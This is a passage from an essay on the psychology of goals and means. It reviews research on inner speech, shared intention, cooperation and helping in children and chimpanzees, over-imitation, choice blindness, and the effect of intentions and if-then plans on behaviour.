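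These results concern means more than goals, however. "Respond in the direction of the weaker signal" is a policy, and the network has no other way to succeed. To test whether it had acquired a goal, we would have to change what its responses did, for instance by reversing every movement, and see whether it found a new response without a new rule. Cole's tasks also prescribe a response. Someone who asks a friend to "get some coffee" gives her a goal and leaves the means to her, but research on instructions has mostly studied the easier case, where the instructions specify the response. In the two-step task, clearer instructions helped people plan, but they did so by explaining how the game worked.

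The networks performed better with the hand-made code than with the instructions, which is also evidence against a special role for language. The networks needed a description that separated each task into reusable parts. Sentences provide such descriptions, and Riveland and Pouget suggest that training with language makes the parts easier to recombine. A creature that represented the parts in some other way might do as well, although nobody could explain a new task to it in a sentence.

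### Talking to oneself

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky claimed that children first use speech with other people and then begin talking to themselves, at first aloud while they play or work and later silently. He also thought that speech at first follows action and later guides it. For example, a small child makes a drawing and then decides what it is, while an older child announces what she is going to draw before she starts.

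The older child states a goal before she starts drawing. But she may have formed the goal without words and then announced it, so watching her can't show that the words did anything. Psychologists have therefore tried to stop people from talking to themselves. In a method called articulatory suppression, participants repeat a word or syllable while they work on another task. If this disrupts their work more than an equally demanding activity without words, such as tapping out a rhythm, inner speech was probably helping.

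Johanne Nedergaard and colleagues reviewed such experiments in 2023. They found that inner speech probably helps people remember and categorise things that have familiar names, do mental arithmetic, and control their own behaviour. They found less evidence that people use it to reason about detailed visual material or to think about what others believe. That last result agrees with the evidence that people with severe aphasia can pass false-belief tests.

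Experiments on switching between tasks are the most relevant to goals. In one type, participants alternate between adding and subtracting. Repeating a word makes them worse at this if they have to remember which operation comes next, but not if a symbol or colour on the page reminds them. So people seem to use inner speech to remind themselves what they are doing, but another reminder can take its place. We would expect this from Altmann and Trafton's theory of memory, in which a suspended goal needs a cue to bring it back. The coffee drinker is less likely to forget why she went to the cash machine if she mutters "coffee, coffee" on the way or carries a note.

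The main doubt about this method is whether the nonverbal comparison task is as hard as the verbal one. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* describes an experiment in which repeating speech disrupted people's performance on a false-belief task, but a nonverbal activity didn't. When other researchers matched the two activities better for difficulty, both were similarly disruptive. According to *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks*, researchers also use many forms of suppression, so two experiments that disagree may not have interfered with speech to the same extent.

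Comparing people who differ in how much they talk to themselves avoids this problem. In 2024 Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan tested 46 people who reported little inner speech and 47 who reported a lot. Those who reported little were worse at remembering words and judging rhymes, but no worse at switching tasks. According to the commentary *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, the memory and rhyme results are an original contribution but don't show that some people have no inner speech at all. The people who reported little may have talked to themselves when they had to switch, in which case the comparison doesn't show whether inner speech helps with switching. Otherwise, they must have had another way to keep track of the task.

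### Goals as verbal rules

Some psychologists give language a much larger role. In *On Having a Goal*, Ramnerö and Törneke (2014) define goal-directed behaviour as behaviour under the influence of goal statements. As behaviour analysts, they explain what people do by circumstances and past rewards rather than by mental representations. They define a goal statement as a rule, stated aloud or silently, that specifies an action and its consequence.

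In one of their examples, a man has lost his glasses, and someone tells him he will find them if he digs into a pot of mashed potatoes. He has presumably never found glasses that way before, so he can't be repeating an action that has worked. He digs because he is following the rule he was given. The same could be true of someone who joins a demonstration after hearing that it will contribute to world peace.

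Ramnerö and Törneke use relational frame theory to explain how a rule can make people want something they have never experienced. According to the theory, people learn to relate things by conventional cues, such as the word "better", as well as by their physical features. Someone who enjoys Scotch whisky and hears that Japanese whisky is better may start to want it without having tasted any. If she has also learned words for time and cause, she can follow a rule of the form "if you do Z, you may get X, which is better than Y".

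The theory also offers an explanation for the finding that people perform better at work when they have more difficult goals, whether or not they reach them. Someone who aims to finish ten tasks can compare her progress with that goal. Learning that she has finished three may encourage her because she is closer to ten, even though she hasn't received any reward for reaching it. If a goal statement only signaled that a reward was likely, a difficult goal should make people try less.

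A goal could be a mental representation of the future in the way that an architect's drawing represents a house nobody has built. The builders can compare their work with the drawing. Ramnerö and Törneke object to calling goals mental representations of the future. They ask what a goal such as world peace could represent, since the future doesn't exist yet. Their objection counts against the much narrower idea that a goal is a copy of an actual event.

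Their definition also excludes rats that stop pressing a lever once its food has lost its value, and apes that find a new way to reach food. These animals act for outcomes without stating goals. Requiring a verbal rule would make language necessary for goal-directed behaviour by definition, so no experiment could test whether it is. The account is more useful as an explanation of how language extends the range of goals people can have.

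A rule like the one about the glasses still joins a goal to a particular means, whereas "Grow coffee" states only a goal. Ramnerö and Törneke can account for such statements as augmentals, which are rules that change how rewarding other things are. Once the woman has told herself that she will grow coffee, she may be pleased to find a gardening catalogue that she would otherwise have thrown away. The phrase could therefore guide her towards a means without specifying one. They make a good theoretical case that a goal statement can work like this, but we would need experiments to show that the effect comes from the statement rather than from a wish she had before she put it into words.

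Ramnerö and Törneke also disagree with an earlier behaviour analyst, William Baum, whose view resembles Prudkov's. Baum holds that the goal is inseparable from the activity, so walking to the beach and walking to the city centre are different activities, not one activity with two goals. Ramnerö and Törneke point out that a person can get to the city centre in several ways, or talk about going there and stay at home. The second case shows that language does make it easy to state a goal that has no action attached to it yet.

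### Does language create the separation?

If language created the separation between goals and means, people should represent the structure of an action only in linguistic form. *Abstract Structural Representations of Goal-Directed Behavior* reports two relevant experiments that use structural priming, in which one example of a structure makes the next easier to process. Participants read a sentence about a sequence of actions faster if the sentences around it had the same arrangement of means and ends.

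"She took out cash, bought beans and made coffee" and "she ground the beans, boiled the water and made coffee" arrange their steps differently. In the first, each step makes the next one possible. In the second, the first two steps are independent of each other, and both serve the third. "He found the key, opened the shed and took out the ladder" has the same arrangement as the first sentence, but with different actions and goals. Readers who become faster when the arrangement repeats must be sensitive to it apart from the particular actions and goals.

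In the second experiment, people watched sequences of actions, and the results suggest that the representations involved are not strictly tied to language. This counts against the idea that people separate goals from means only through grammar. The participants were adults who could have described the actions to themselves, so the experiment can't show how they first acquired these representations. Apes and infants provide better evidence on that point because, even without language, they can recognise goals and, to some extent, change the means they use.

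Language also does more than express a separation that people have already made. Replacing sweets with numerals changed what the chimpanzees did, and preventing people from talking to themselves can make it harder to keep track of a task. Gennari (2025), in *Situating language in higher-order cognition*, proposes that people draw on language in nonverbal tasks when it suits their current goal and the demands of the task. On this view, language is one resource among several, which would explain why some experiments find that it matters and others don't. The view also implies that a person can have a goal before using language to pursue it, although participants in experiments usually get their goals from the experimenter's instructions.

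Language most plausibly extends the separation of goals from means. With words, people can remind themselves of a goal whenever they need to, and they can follow descriptions of means they have never tried. The evidence is weakest for the ability that the woman with no coffee plants needs, which is to adopt an unfamiliar goal and keep it until she finds a means. Researchers could test this by giving some children a phrase for a new outcome and others a picture of it, then making the only method they know useless. If the children given the phrase searched longer for another method, words would have some advantage over pictures. If the picture worked equally well, any lasting reminder of the goal may be enough.

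## How does cooperation separate a goal from the means to it?

When two people work together, they usually do different things to bring about the same result. If one person scrapes the old paint off a house while another mixes the new paint, neither can state the goal just by describing her own movements. Each needs some idea of a painted house that doesn't depend on who does what. Cooperation may therefore give people a reason to separate goals from means. Even Prudkov, who thinks the mind builds the two together, accepts that they are separate in social practice.

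### Painting a house together

In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (2022) explains joint work by starting with how one person plans. Someone might intend to visit his sister in Boston next month without having decided how to get from the airport to her house. This partial plan commits him to a goal, leaves him some means to work out, and rules out incompatible options such as buying a ticket to Paris.

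Two people who intend to do something together have what he calls a shared intention, and one of his standard examples is painting a house. Suppose that Anna and Ben want to paint theirs. On Bratman's account, they share an intention if five things are true:

- Each intends that the two of them paint the house, and not only that she or he does some painting.
- Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention. Bratman contrasts this with a gangster who says "we're going to San Francisco together" and throws the other person into the boot of his car.
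- Each intends that they follow plans that mesh, and that they respond to what the other does.
- Each will keep the intention, other things being equal, only as long as the other does.
- All of this is out in the open between them.

Plans mesh if they can all succeed together, so they don't have to be the same. Anna may have decided to start at the front without caring which brushes they use, while Ben cares only about the brushes. If Anna plans to paint the whole house red and Ben plans to paint it all blue, their plans don't mesh. They can still share the intention to paint the house before settling on a colour, provided each intends to end up with plans that mesh.

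Anna and Ben also don't have to agree on why they are painting the house. Anna may want it to look more cheerful, and Ben may want to get rid of the mildew. The painted house is then a subgoal for both, but it serves a different final goal for each. So partners have to distinguish the shared goal from their private reasons as well as from their separate jobs. Cooperation can fail because of a problem with either the jobs or the reasons. If Ben discovers a cheap wash that removes mildew, he may lose interest in painting even if the work is going well.

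Anna's intention also gives her a reason to help Ben. If he needs someone to hold the ladder, she should hold it, because her intention includes his part of the work.

On this theory, however, cooperation uses an ability people already have to separate a goal from the means to it. The traveller to Boston, for example, is planning alone, yet he has a goal with some of the means left open. Bratman thinks there may be creatures that can plan in this way but can't share intentions. He claims only that his five conditions are enough for a shared intention, and allows that other psychological mechanisms might also be enough. He answers the worry that the conditions demand too much thought by saying that much of their content can be implicit, for instance in a readiness to feel annoyed with oneself for letting a partner down.

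In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, Margaret Gilbert argues that people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body". She thinks that shared intentions don't consist of personal ones at all. On her view, the goal belongs to Anna and Ben together, and they owe it to each other to pursue it. Bratman answers that devoted readers of Ayn Rand, who deny having any such obligations, could still play in a string quartet. Butterfill (2025) suggests that each account may be right about different cases.

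### Joint goals and individual roles

In *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* (2022), the psychologist Michael Tomasello gives cooperation a larger part in how human thinking evolved. He describes one possible history in which early humans at some point had to find food together or starve, and evolved the skills and motives to form joint goals, which "we" pursue and in which each partner has a role. In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), he places this ability last in a sequence of four forms of agency.

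| Form of agency | Living example | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Lizards | Act towards a goal, and hold back when the situation is wrong |
| Intentional | Squirrels | Imagine possible actions and their results before choosing one |
| Rational | Great apes | Reflect on its own choices, and understand what causes events and other animals' actions |
| Socially normative | People | Form goals with others, and hold itself and them to those goals |

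Each form keeps the abilities of the earlier ones. An agent that compares possible actions before choosing can already consider more than one means to a goal, so on this scheme, too, goals were partly separate from means before cooperation evolved. People add a goal that several individuals pursue through different roles. The evidence for the order in which these abilities evolved is indirect, because it comes from living species. Experiments can test more directly whether children form joint goals and apes do not.

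One sign that two people share a goal is that when one stops, the other tries to get him to continue. In *Cooperative activities in young children and chimpanzees*, Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006) had an adult play four cooperative games with children aged 18 to 24 months and with three young chimpanzees, and stop taking part at a set point in each game. Every child tried at least once to get him to continue, and no chimpanzee ever did. Tomasello reports that children also did this in games they could have played alone, which suggests that they didn't just want a useful helper back. Bonobos have since prodded human partners to go on playing, though in one study they didn't do the same with each other.

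Another experiment separates a joint goal from a particular means. Pairs of chimpanzees or four-year-old children could get a reward only if both chose the same one of several boxes. After enough trials, a pair of chimpanzees might settle on one box. When the experimenters gave these chimpanzees new partners, the new pairs took just as long to settle. Children agreed quickly, and faster with each new partner. Tomasello's interpretation is that the chimpanzees had learned to choose a certain box, while the children understood that any box would do as long as both chose it.

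Someone who represents both roles in a joint task should also find it easier to switch roles. Fletcher, Warneken and Tomasello (2012), in *Differences in cognitive processes underlying the collaborative activities of children and chimpanzees*, tested this with chimpanzees and with children aged three and five. In two tasks, partners had to do different things to solve a problem. Some participants were beginners when they took the second role, and others had already played the first role with a different partner. Children who had played the first role did better in the second than beginners did. Chimpanzees could perform the complementary roles, but having played one did not reliably help them with the other.

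Fletcher and colleagues conclude that children combine both roles into a "birds-eye-view" of the task. With this view, Anna could take over the scraping even if she has only painted so far, because she understands what scraping contributes. Tomasello (2020) remarks that people see roles everywhere and even talk about the role of rivers in a rainforest.

The evidence that chimpanzees don't understand a partner's role is weaker than it first appears. Warren, McEwen and Call (2025) point out in *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) mentally represent collaboration?* that Fletcher's chimpanzees learned the second role 50% faster if they had played the first, although the difference could be due to chance. Tomasello himself thinks the task may have been too complicated for them. In a simpler task, where two partners needed different tools, most chimpanzees who had both tools gave their partner the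 right one, so they must have known something about what the partner had to do. Children may also have done better partly because they are better at learning by watching, whether or not they share a goal with the person they watch.

### Supplying the means to someone else's goal

Helping requires less than a joint goal, because the helper only has to recognise what another person wants and find a way to bring it about. Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, gave 24 infants aged 18 months ten chances to help a man they had just met. The tasks involved four kinds of problem, and each task had a control version in which the man did something similar but had no problem.

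| Kind of problem | What went wrong | Control version |
|---|---|---|
| Out of reach | He drops a marker and can't reach it | He throws the marker on the floor on purpose |
| Obstacle | He tries to put magazines into a cabinet but bumps into its closed doors | He bumps into the doors while lifting the magazines on top |
| Wrong result | A book slips off the stack he is making | He puts the book next to the stack |
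| Wrong means | He drops a spoon through a hole and reaches in after it, unaware of a flap at the side | He throws the spoon in on purpose |

Each infant saw five tasks with the problem and five without it. In six of the ten tasks, including at least one of each kind, infants did the helpful thing more often when there was a problem. Twenty-two of the 24 infants helped at least once. They took about five seconds on average to help, and 84% of the helpful acts came in the first ten seconds, before the man had looked at the child or mentioned his problem.

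The spoon is the most informative case. An infant who opened the flap kept the man's goal and replaced his means with a better one he didn't know about. Earlier experiments showed that infants expect people to act efficiently, but here the infants had to find an efficient action themselves. At 18 months they could say few words or none, and nobody had asked them for anything.

Warneken and Tomasello also gave similar tasks to three chimpanzees who had grown up with humans. All three fetched objects that a familiar carer was reaching for. They did so 5, 10 and 9 times, compared with 0, 3 and 0 times in the control version. They didn't reliably help in the tasks involving obstacles, wrong results or wrong means. An outstretched arm makes both the goal and the remedy fairly obvious, so the chimpanzees may have been willing to help in the other tasks but unable to see how.

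Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous altruism by chimpanzees*, later found that chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human as much as infants did. Chimpanzees also used a newly learned skill to help an unrelated chimpanzee reach food. So animals without language can supply a means to someone else's goal, at least when the goal is easy to see.

### Asking for a result or for an action

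When people ask for help, they can leave out either the means or the goal. Someone who asks "Could you get us some coffee?" states the goal and lets the helper decide how to get it. "Could you put the kettle on?" mentions only a means. The water might be for coffee, pasta or a hot-water bottle, and a helper who doesn't know which can't tell what else would do if the kettle is broken.

*Using language* (Clark, 1996) gives examples of both kinds of delegation. When Clark dictates a letter, his secretary types the words he has chosen, whatever he wants to achieve with them. A president's speechwriter has to choose the words herself, so she needs to know much more about the president's goals than the secretary does about Clark's.

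The wording of a request doesn't always show whether the speaker wants just the action it names or a further goal. If two colleagues have coffee together at eleven every morning, "Could you put the kettle on?" may really be a request for coffee. Herbert Clark, a psychologist of language, explains how people can tell. He treats language use as a joint action, like waltzing, in which each partner has to fit their steps to the other's. Similarly, a speaker succeeds only if the listener works out what he means. Speaker and listener both rely on their common ground, the knowledge and beliefs that they think they share.

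In one of Clark's examples, Alan points at a pavement and asks Barbara whether she saw his dog run by. He intends her to recognise what he wants from her, partly by recognising this intention. He literally asks for a yes or a no. If Barbara saw the dog in the park instead, "no" would be correct but useless to him. Both know that people who ask such questions usually want their dogs back. She can use this common ground to infer the goal he didn't mention from the action he asked for, and tell him about the park.

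When common ground isn't enough, people talking face to face can ask questions. The colleague can say "For coffee?" on her way to the kettle. The writer of a note can't answer questions while someone reads it, so he has to guess what the reader will need to know.

Even infants seem to care about being understood as well as about getting what they want. Tomasello describes an experiment in which infants asked for a toy horse. The adult handed it over but said, "Oh, you want the cow? Sorry, I can only give you the horse." The infants were often dissatisfied and repeated the request, although they already had the horse. In a roughly comparable experiment, apes that had pointed at food reacted the same way whether a person looked at the wrong object or understood but did nothing.

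A helper may also decide that the person has asked for the wrong thing. Hepach et al. (2019) conclude that young children help more paternalistically than chimpanzees do. Helping paternalistically means acting on one's own view of what someone needs, which may differ from what they request. If Ben asks for a brush that is falling apart, Anna may bring him a better one. This works only if she has understood his goal. If he wanted the old brush to clean out the gutter, using the better one would ruin it.

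Someone who carries out a request doesn't have to share the goal behind it. If Anna and Ben hire a painter, he may care only about his wages, like Anscombe's man who pumped water because it was his job. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, limits his account to small groups in which nobody has authority over the others, such as two people singing a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor, so it often doesn't cover delegation at work. A worker who is told only the means is predictable but may get stuck when something unexpected happens. Specifying only the goal lets the worker adapt, but he may choose means that the employer would have refused.

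### Copying useless steps

Children who open a flap to retrieve a man's spoon have worked out what he wants from what he is doing. But children also copy actions that plainly contribute nothing to the result, which psychologists call over-imitation. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, compared 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda with 16 three- and four-year-olds in Scotland. A person showed them how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. She first poked the stick into a hole in the top, where it only hit a barrier, and then pulled the reward out through a hole in the front. One version of the box was opaque, and the other was clear, so anyone could see that poking the top did nothing.

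The table gives the median share of pokes that went into the useless hole.

| Group | Opaque box, used first | Clear box, used second | Clear box, used first | Opaque box, used second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 59% | 6% | 0% | 8% |
| Children | 71% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

The chimpanzees largely stopped poking the top once they could see inside. Those who began with the clear box mostly ignored the top of the opaque one too. The children poked the top hole whichever box they had, and also copied exactly how the demonstrator opened the box. Some researchers doubt that the chimpanzees imitated anyone even with the opaque box, since poking sticks into holes comes naturally to them and they may have learned only where to poke. That doubt doesn't affect the contrast between the opaque and clear boxes.

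Children may also copy a useless step very persistently. *The direct perception hypothesis* describes a three-year-old who twisted a pin 161 times after seeing someone twist it, although the pin had no function. Psychologists have proposed three main explanations for such copying, which imply different things about the child's goal.

| Why the child copies the step | What the step is for her | When she should stop |
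|---|---|---|
| She thinks it helps to get the reward | A means, chosen by mistake | When she learns that it does nothing |
| She thinks it is the proper way to do it | Part of the goal | When she learns that people needn't do it that way |
| She wants to be like the adult or to please him | A means to a social goal | When she no longer cares about this |

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, favour mistaken causal belief as the explanation for overimitation. They trained children aged three to five to pick out unnecessary actions, such as stroking a jar with a feather before taking a toy out of it. The children then watched an adult use unfamiliar objects and still copied the unnecessary actions, often under time pressure and even after a direct warning. Lyons and colleagues argue that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as part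 of how the object works. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* cites a finding that fits this. Children copied a useless step less often if the adult used a different tool for it than for the useful step, perhaps because this helped them judge each step separately.

But mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* describes an experiment with familiar objects, so the children were unlikely to be confused about causes. Even so, 62% of them copied an unnecessary action at least once, and older children did it more. Children who copied an action later rated it as sillier than those who hadn't copied it did. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* reports that adults copy useless actions more faithfully than preschool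 children do, though adults presumably understand causes better.

A wish to please the adult explains some cases. In Horner and Whiten's pilot study, children thought the game was about copying and were eager to show how well they could do it. So in the main experiment, the demonstrator told the children to do whatever they thought necessary and left the room, but they still copied her. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports over-imitation in children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment and had no social contact with the person they copied. These people may have assumed that each step was needed for some reason they couldn't see, and would have dropped it with experience. The results are stronger evidence against a wish to please than against a wish to belong, because people can want to resemble others even without an audience.

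The idea that children see the step as a norm can explain why they copy it when they are alone and know it is useless. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) explain that it also implies children will expect everyone to perform the step and regard leaving it out as a mistake. In their 2013 experiment, children protested when a puppet left out a useless step. They protested more if the adult had introduced the sequence with a made-up verb, as a way of doing things, than if she had presented it as a way to get a result. A child who only wanted the result for herself would have no reason to object to the puppet's shortcut.

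People can turn a means into part of a goal by treating it as the proper way to act. This looks irrational when the goal is to get a sticker out of a box, but many social practices have no independent result by which to judge the method. A greeting counts as a greeting only because other people perform it that way, and the same is true of words. A child can find a quicker way to get a toy out of a jar, but she can't invent a shorter word for "coffee" and expect other people to know what she wants.

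## Do the goals people state govern what they do?

When a woman says she is going to grow her own coffee, her statement matters in agent theory only if it helps to explain what she does. She might have bought a coffee plant because it stood next to the till, and thought of the ambition later, when a friend asked about the plant. There is good evidence that people make up explanations in this way, but also that changing their intentions changes their behaviour.

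### Explaining a choice afterwards

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that position had mattered.

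Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their own choices by picking a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, rather than by observing the mental process that produced the choice. Their explanations are therefore often right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. If the coffee drinker says she went to the café because the tin was empty, she is probably correct, but her neighbour could have given the same explanation.

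They also describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When someone was stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, the person tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier also tried twirling a weight on a cord as a hint, which helped nobody, but people who saw both hints credited the twirling.

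In both studies, though, people knew what they were trying to do. Maier's participants made a pendulum because they wanted to tie the cords together. They were wrong only about what had given them the idea. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Critics objected to some of their statistics, and a reanalysis of a related study found that people did have some access to their reasons. The stocking study therefore shows that people can be wrong about why they chose something, but not how often this happens.

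### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving reasons that can't be true. An experimenter showed a participant photographs of two women, and the participant pointed at the more attractive one. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table. On three of the 15 rounds, he used a hidden second card to hand over the rejected face. The participant picked it up, looked at it and explained why he or she had chosen it.

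The researchers analysed 354 switches across 120 participants. Participants noticed 13% of the switches at the time, and at most 26% counting those they picked out in an interview afterwards. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would notice such a switch if somebody tried it.

Independent raters found that people explained the choices they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the ones they had. Some praised a feature found only in the face they had rejected, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as "she smiled" about a solemn-looking woman, so some trace of the original reason had survived.

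Hall (2010) reports similar results for the taste of jam and the smell of tea. People noticed no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

These experiments count against the idea that people always check what they get against what they wanted. But the participants did point at the face they preferred, and getting the wrong photograph had no consequences for them. Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most people would have spotted the switches if asked to look for them. People may act on a goal and still not notice that they got something else, like a customer who goes to a café for coffee and absent-mindedly drinks the wrong one.

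### Chater's claim that people improvise their goals

The psychologist Nick Chater goes much further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), arguing that people have no hidden beliefs and desires to consult. When asked what they want or why they did something, they improvise an answer that makes sense of what they have done. He compares this to interpreting a character in a novel, who has no motives beyond those the text supports. People still behave fairly consistently because each improvisation draws on memories of earlier ones, roughly as a judge follows precedents.

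Choice blindness fits this account well. In a later experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, people chose between the same faces again and tended to pick the one they had wrongly been told they preferred, so the made-up preference served as a precedent for the later choice.

But the account is less convincing for goals that matter to people. After the participants in Valentin's experiment had drunk their fill of one drink, they chose it less often, without first being asked to explain themselves. Something about what they wanted was already guiding them. Chater could say that the mind improvises wants too, from thirst and from memories of drinks. That would make goals temporary, but they could still guide an action while they last.

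### Changing what people intend

If someone states a goal before acting, they can't have made it up afterwards to explain what they did. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, report an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and later behaviour, from reviews covering 422 studies. Intentions therefore account for about 28% of the variance in behaviour. But this correlation doesn't show that intentions cause behaviour, since someone who already runs every week will both intend to run and do so, even if the intention has no effect.

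*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments in which one randomly chosen group received a treatment that strengthened its intentions. The treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. The average treated person had stronger intentions than about 75% of the untreated group. If 50 out of 100 people would have acted without the treatment, roughly 64 would act with it. A fairly large change in intentions therefore produced a modest change in behaviour.

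The effect may be smaller for behaviour that takes sustained effort. McDermott (2016) contrasts Webb and Sheeran's result with Rhodes and Dickau's 2012 meta-analysis of experiments on physical activity, where intentions rose by 0.45 standard deviations but behaviour by only 0.15. That would mean about 56 people out of 100 acting instead of 50.

Even these figures may overstate the effect of intentions, because a treatment that strengthens an intention can also change behavior in other ways. A free gym visit might strengthen someone's intention to exercise and also show her where the changing rooms are.

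The gap between what people intend and what they do comes mostly from people who intend to act and don't. In the health studies that Sheeran reviewed in 2002, people who intended to act did so only 53% of the time. Far fewer people acted without having intended to, so a person who says she won't take up running is more predictable than one who says she will.

Some of these failures are lapses of memory. Sheeran and Webb cite an experiment in which, after a five-second delay, 8% of young, healthy people forgot to do what they had intended, and 24% forgot when their attention was divided. Intentions that stay the same over time predict behaviour much better, in one case six years later. Practice at first makes an intention a better predictor by making it more stable, but with more practice the behaviour becomes a habit and the intention predicts it less well.

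### Adding a means to a stated goal

Many intentions in these studies already specify an action. Sheeran and Webb distinguish a goal intention, such as finishing a paper, from a behavioural intention, such as spending Monday morning on it. Researchers use if-then plans, called implementation intentions, to study what a means adds to a goal people already hold. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that a goal intention specifies only the end state. The "if" part of an if-then plan specifies when and where to act, and the "then" part specifies how. Someone who wants to eat better might decide, "If I feel hungry in the office, then I will go out and buy a salad."

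In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants and found that if-then plans improved people's success by 0.65 standard deviations. The latest large update, by Sheeran and colleagues, covers 642 tests. According to Melum and Martiny-Huenger's *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (2026), its estimate was 0.43 for the 373 tests with a clear if-then plan, which were mostly laboratory studies in which researchers supplied the plan.

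The effect of making plans varies greatly with the goal and the people. Cooke, McEwan and Norman (2022), in *The effect of forming implementation intentions on alcohol consumption*, found that plans reduced weekly drinking by only 0.14 standard deviations. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* reports an average effect of 0.31. That average fell to 0.18 without some small studies that had unusually large effects, but rose to 0.52 without the studies at high risk of bias.

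| Tests of if-then plans | Effect in standard deviations | Successes per 100 people, if 50 would succeed without a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of goal, 2006 | 0.65 | 74 |
| Many kinds of goal, latest update, clear if-then plans | 0.43 | 67 |
| Children's goals | 0.31 | 62 |
| Drinking less alcohol | 0.14 | 56 |

Melum and Martiny-Huenger's own analysis combined 12 comparisons involving 2,399 adults and found a small effect. People who made if-then plans reported eating 0.29 more portions of fruit and vegetables a day, or about two more a week, than control groups who were encouraged to eat more of them but got no help forming such plans. The reports may be inaccurate, since people who have written a plan may not like to admit that they didn't follow it.

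In the 642 tests, such plans worked better for people who were highly motivated to reach the goal. This suggests that the plans don't simply create an instant habit. If they did, a woman who got hungry in the office would go out for salad whether or not she still wanted to eat better. Researchers could check this more directly with a devaluation test, in which they give people a good reason to abandon the goal after making the plan and see whether the cue still sets off the action.

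### Holding people to what they say

The philosopher Victoria McGeer offers a way to reconcile people's poor explanations with their moderately reliable intentions. In her view, when people say what they want, they are often committing themselves to behave in a way that makes the statement true, rather than reporting a fact they have discovered about their minds. Someone could therefore be bad at explaining why she chose a pair of stockings and still be fairly good at doing what she said she would.

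Other people help make such statements true. Suppose Anna tells Ben she will start painting their house on Saturday. Ben buys the paint and cancels his other plans. If she stays in bed, he will complain, and he may not rely on her next time. She knows this, so she gets up and starts painting. Ben's prediction that she would paint succeeds partly because he was ready to hold her to what she had said. McGeer thinks people learn to hold themselves to their statements too, so they can keep to them when nobody is watching.

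Tadeusz Zawidzki develops a broader version in *Mindshaping* (2013). Mindshaping is anything people do to make someone's mind and behaviour fit a pattern, such as teaching, imitating, or punishing those who break a norm. Zawidzki argues that people can work out each other's beliefs and desires only because mindshaping has already made them alike. Behaviour has too many possible explanations for anyone to work out a stranger's mind from scratch. Most theories instead treat skill at working out other minds as the reason people cooperate well. Zawidzki's account offers an answer to Bennett's problem that a walk to the café fits many combinations of belief and desire. The neighbour can rule most of them out because she grew up with the same customs.

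Some of the research on intentions supports this view. In *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, Wood, Conner and colleagues combined 116 tests and found that asking people whether they intend or expect to do something changes what they do by 0.24 standard deviations. The effect is larger for socially desirable behaviour. Harkin and colleagues found in a 2016 review that tracking progress helps people reach their goals, especially if they report their progress or make it public.

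Sheeran and Webb describe two findings that point the other way. Intentions based on social pressure predict behaviour less well than those based on a person's own beliefs about the outcome. People are also less likely to carry out an intention about the kind of person they want to be if others have noticed it, apparently because they already feel like that person. For example, a student who announces that she will become a great lawyer may then study less.

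McGeer could answer that noticing an intention isn't the same as holding someone to it, since nobody was going to complain if the student didn't study. The finding about social pressure is harder to answer. Zawidzki could say that society also shaped the personal beliefs that predict behaviour better, but then almost any result would fit his theory.

### Goals copied from other people

An online essay about social agency, written in 2023 and posted in 2026, gives imitation an even larger role. It argues that long-term planning is a collection of separate behaviours people learn from each other, not a general ability that grows out of simpler skills. For example, many school leavers look at universities because people like them do so at that age, and they may never have worked out what a degree would get them. The behaviour looks goal-directed because people who behaved this way in the past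 tended to succeed, and others copied them. Cultural selection would then have fitted people's behaviour to goals they needn't have had in mind, much as evolution fitted the pigeon's pecking to its surroundings.

The essay's main argument concerns delayed rewards. If someone orders a cake that arrives a week later, the pleasure comes too late for the brain to connect it with the order through ordinary reinforcement. The essay suggests that the person learned from others both the habit of ordering ahead and the belief that food will arrive.

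But if she orders the cake because she wants it and believes that ordering will bring it, she is acting for a goal by Heyes and Dickinson's criteria, even if she learned everything she knows about bakeries from her mother. The essay also relies heavily on its author's failure to notice any planning in his or her own mind. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people can't observe such processes well, so not noticing them is weak evidence that they aren't there. The essay accepts that someone can imagine a dream job and work backwards to a plan, though it holds that such planning grows out of social stories.

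### Did people have the goals all along?

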